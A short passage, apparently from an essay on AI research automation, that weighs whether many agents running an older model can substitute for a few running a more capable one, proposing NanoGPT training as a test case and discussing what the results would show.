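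The researchers could also give the problem to a few agents running a more capable model. If ten of them achieved more in a week than 10,000 agents running the older model, that would support the objector's view that more agents can't make up for a lack of ability. It would also show how much a large group, even a very inefficient one, could gain by building a better successor.

NanoGPT is an unusually convenient problem for a large group because it trains quickly and has a clear measure of success. Research on the largest models involves much longer waits and harder choices about what to try. If adding agents soon stopped helping on NanoGPT, even with better tools, that would therefore be strong evidence for the objection. Steady gains up to 10,000 agents would be weaker evidence for the reply, because the same agents might still interfere with each other on a project where each test took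 three months.
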